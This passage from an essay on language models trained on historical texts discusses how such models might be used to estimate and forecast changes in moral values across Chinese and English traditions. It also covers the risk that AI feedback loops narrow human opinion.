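Old Chinese books are hard to date because the digital collections rarely record when an author wrote them. The first version of the Chinese model assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection effectively ended in 1644, with twentieth-century material scattered through it. The rebuilt collection is far cleaner, but its coverage stops nearer 1820 than 1840 because officials did not compile the court records of the next reign until 1856.

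How a model learned to converse matters more to a study of values than a stray fact about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and similar old books. They then had Claude, a modern model, grade its answers, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic. A moral questionnaire given to talkie might therefore measure some of Claude's manners along with the opinions of 1930.

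Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took a stricter approach in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Each of its example answers uses only words from the old passage it is based on, apart from a short list of function words. A modern model still helped write some of the questions and select the examples.

A harder problem is that a training cutoff doesn't isolate a direction of change, because a model trained on everything up to 1930 blends a century or more of opinion into one profile. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that talkie was only modestly good at writing in the style of a given decade, and that its nineteenth-century passages tended to sound too modern.

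Comparing two models with different training cutoffs can understate moral change, because the later model's training data also includes the earlier model's texts. Suppose that support for some value is 0.3 in texts before 1800 and 0.6 in texts from the next forty years, which make up a fifth of the later model's training data. If the later model simply averaged its training texts, its score would be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the apparent rise would be 0.06 instead of 0.3.

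Models of separate periods would avoid this, and researchers have already trained small ones on five periods of English. For Chinese, the Lüshi-1840 project trained two smaller models, one on texts up to 1644 and the other on texts up to 1840, but only to test the cutoffs. Neither can answer a questionnaire, and the later model was also trained on the earlier one's texts.

It is also unclear how well any such model represents the people of its period. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people try to predict the moral judgments of either talkie or a modern model. Those who used talkie became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past. But Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people at the time believed. One way to check is to compare a model's answers with opinions known from other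 evidence, as Chen and colleagues did for the officials who argued over Wang Anshi's reforms.

The held-out test is therefore possible in principle, but not with existing models. It needs English and Chinese models of the same two periods, trained on similar kinds of text. There may be too little English text from before 1700 to train a good model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a set of models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, shows that the approach extends to other languages. But Polish authors read French and German books, so Polish would add less to an estimate of t than Arabic or Persian. For now, scoring the old texts directly is the more practical way to run the test, despite that method's weaknesses.

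### What designers can do

The obvious remedy is to add texts from more traditions, as Qiu and colleagues hope to do. This could supply the additional civilizations needed to estimate t, if the designer keeps their records separate. If the designer pools all the texts, English will still dominate by volume. Adding languages doesn't guarantee more moral outlooks either, since the Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested leaned Western. Farid and colleagues found that the training texts related to a model's answers differed considerably between languages, while its reasoning stayed much the same. Adding traditions mainly requires scholarly labour, since someone has to find, transcribe and date the books.

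Another option is to estimate a separate direction for each tradition, with partial pooling to stabilize the estimates for traditions with sparse records. Forecasts for China would then draw mainly on Chinese trends. The estimates would be noisier, and someone would have to decide which tradition each user belongs to. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, a sentence such as "I am from India" seemed to make all three models' advice more group-oriented. A woman in Delhi who wants help refusing an arranged marriage could get less of it because she is Indian. Where a government controls what people publish, the local direction would also partly reflect what the government wants published.

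Naming the country doesn't fully remove the Western lean, even from a model's account of present values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which naming the country improved the fit of later GPT models for 71 to 81 percent of countries but left some of the Western lean.

A more ambitious system would learn the conditions under which morals change, such as rising security or looser family ties, and so could predict reversals as well as gains. But estimating the effects of, say, five conditions requires many more than five independent societies with long records, and scholars still dispute what causes moral change. The system would also have to predict the conditions themselves.

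Choosing the wrong conditions can be worse than ignoring them. When Pi and colleagues gave an untrained model three relevant news events, its score for Chinese groups rose from 67 to 72, but it fell from 67 to 50 when the three events were random.

An AI system could also use moral reasoning to work out which changes the best arguments support, regardless of where values are heading. Only this response could deal with a question nobody has yet asked. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, gave models a list of 37 grounds for moral judgment, drawn from philosophy and psychology. A model first selects the grounds that suit the situation and the culture, then reasons from them in the user's language. Prompting alone helped one of three small models and hurt the other two. Further training on the models' own successful answers raised all three average scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points out of 100.

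In the team's own benchmark, the correct answer follows from a description of what a fictional person values. A high score therefore shows that a system can apply someone's values, not that it can work out which values are right. There is no answer key for the second task, so this response is the hardest to check. The preference for arguments from consequences in five of Farid's six languages suggests that the reasoning also depends on the training text. A list of grounds can import assumptions too. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the choice of contractarianism for a Korean user reflects Confucian values, although that theory is usually traced to Hobbes.

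The simplest response is not to extrapolate. The system would instead follow present values and change when people do. In ProgressGym's tests, this worked about as well as forecasting. The system would repeat today's moral errors until enough people noticed them, and probably for some years afterwards, since current models already lag behind the surveys. Its designers would still have to choose whose values to follow. Even so, following present values is the most defensible default until a learned direction has passed a held-out test. Designers could show people a forecast, with its uncertainty, without training a system to act on it.

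### When AI systems influence the record

All these responses assume that the record is independent of the AI system. Books printed in 1800 are, but anything written since chatbots became common is less so. If people in Lagos, Delhi and Berlin draft their essays with the same few models, their writing may grow more alike even if their communities have little contact.

Qiu and colleagues studied this danger in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). They define lock-in as a state in which a feedback loop has left a whole population confident in false beliefs. People learn from an AI system, the system learns from what they write, and each updates on the other's agreement as if it were new evidence. In their mathematical model, this loop causes lock-in when combined with too much trust in the AI system. In their simulations, diversity of opinion shrinks well before beliefs become fixed, so a loss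 of diversity could serve as an early warning.

The researchers looked for that warning in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. They describe this as partial support for the hypothesis. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the timing alone doesn't show that people's thinking narrowed.

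Feedback of this kind could make a learned direction look universal. Suppose that each year, people everywhere moved a tenth of the remaining distance toward the values in a chatbot's advice. After ten years, the gap between any two countries would be about a third of its original size (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Countries that started on the same side of the chatbot's values would also have moved in the same direction. A forecaster who didn't know about the chatbot would take this as confirmation of a worldwide trend.

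The evidence would also be weaker. By the formula for the effective number of cases, 20 countries count as about seven independent cases if the correlation between their changes is 0.1, but as only about three if shared AI advice raises it to 0.3.

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey falls in the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so chatbots may have influenced some of the answers. Asking respondents how often they consult a chatbot would help detect this influence, although frequent users also tend to differ from other people in age and education. For texts, the safest course is to preserve dated collections from before ChatGPT appeared and run held-out tests on those, because a test on later writing would partly measure an AI system against its own influence.
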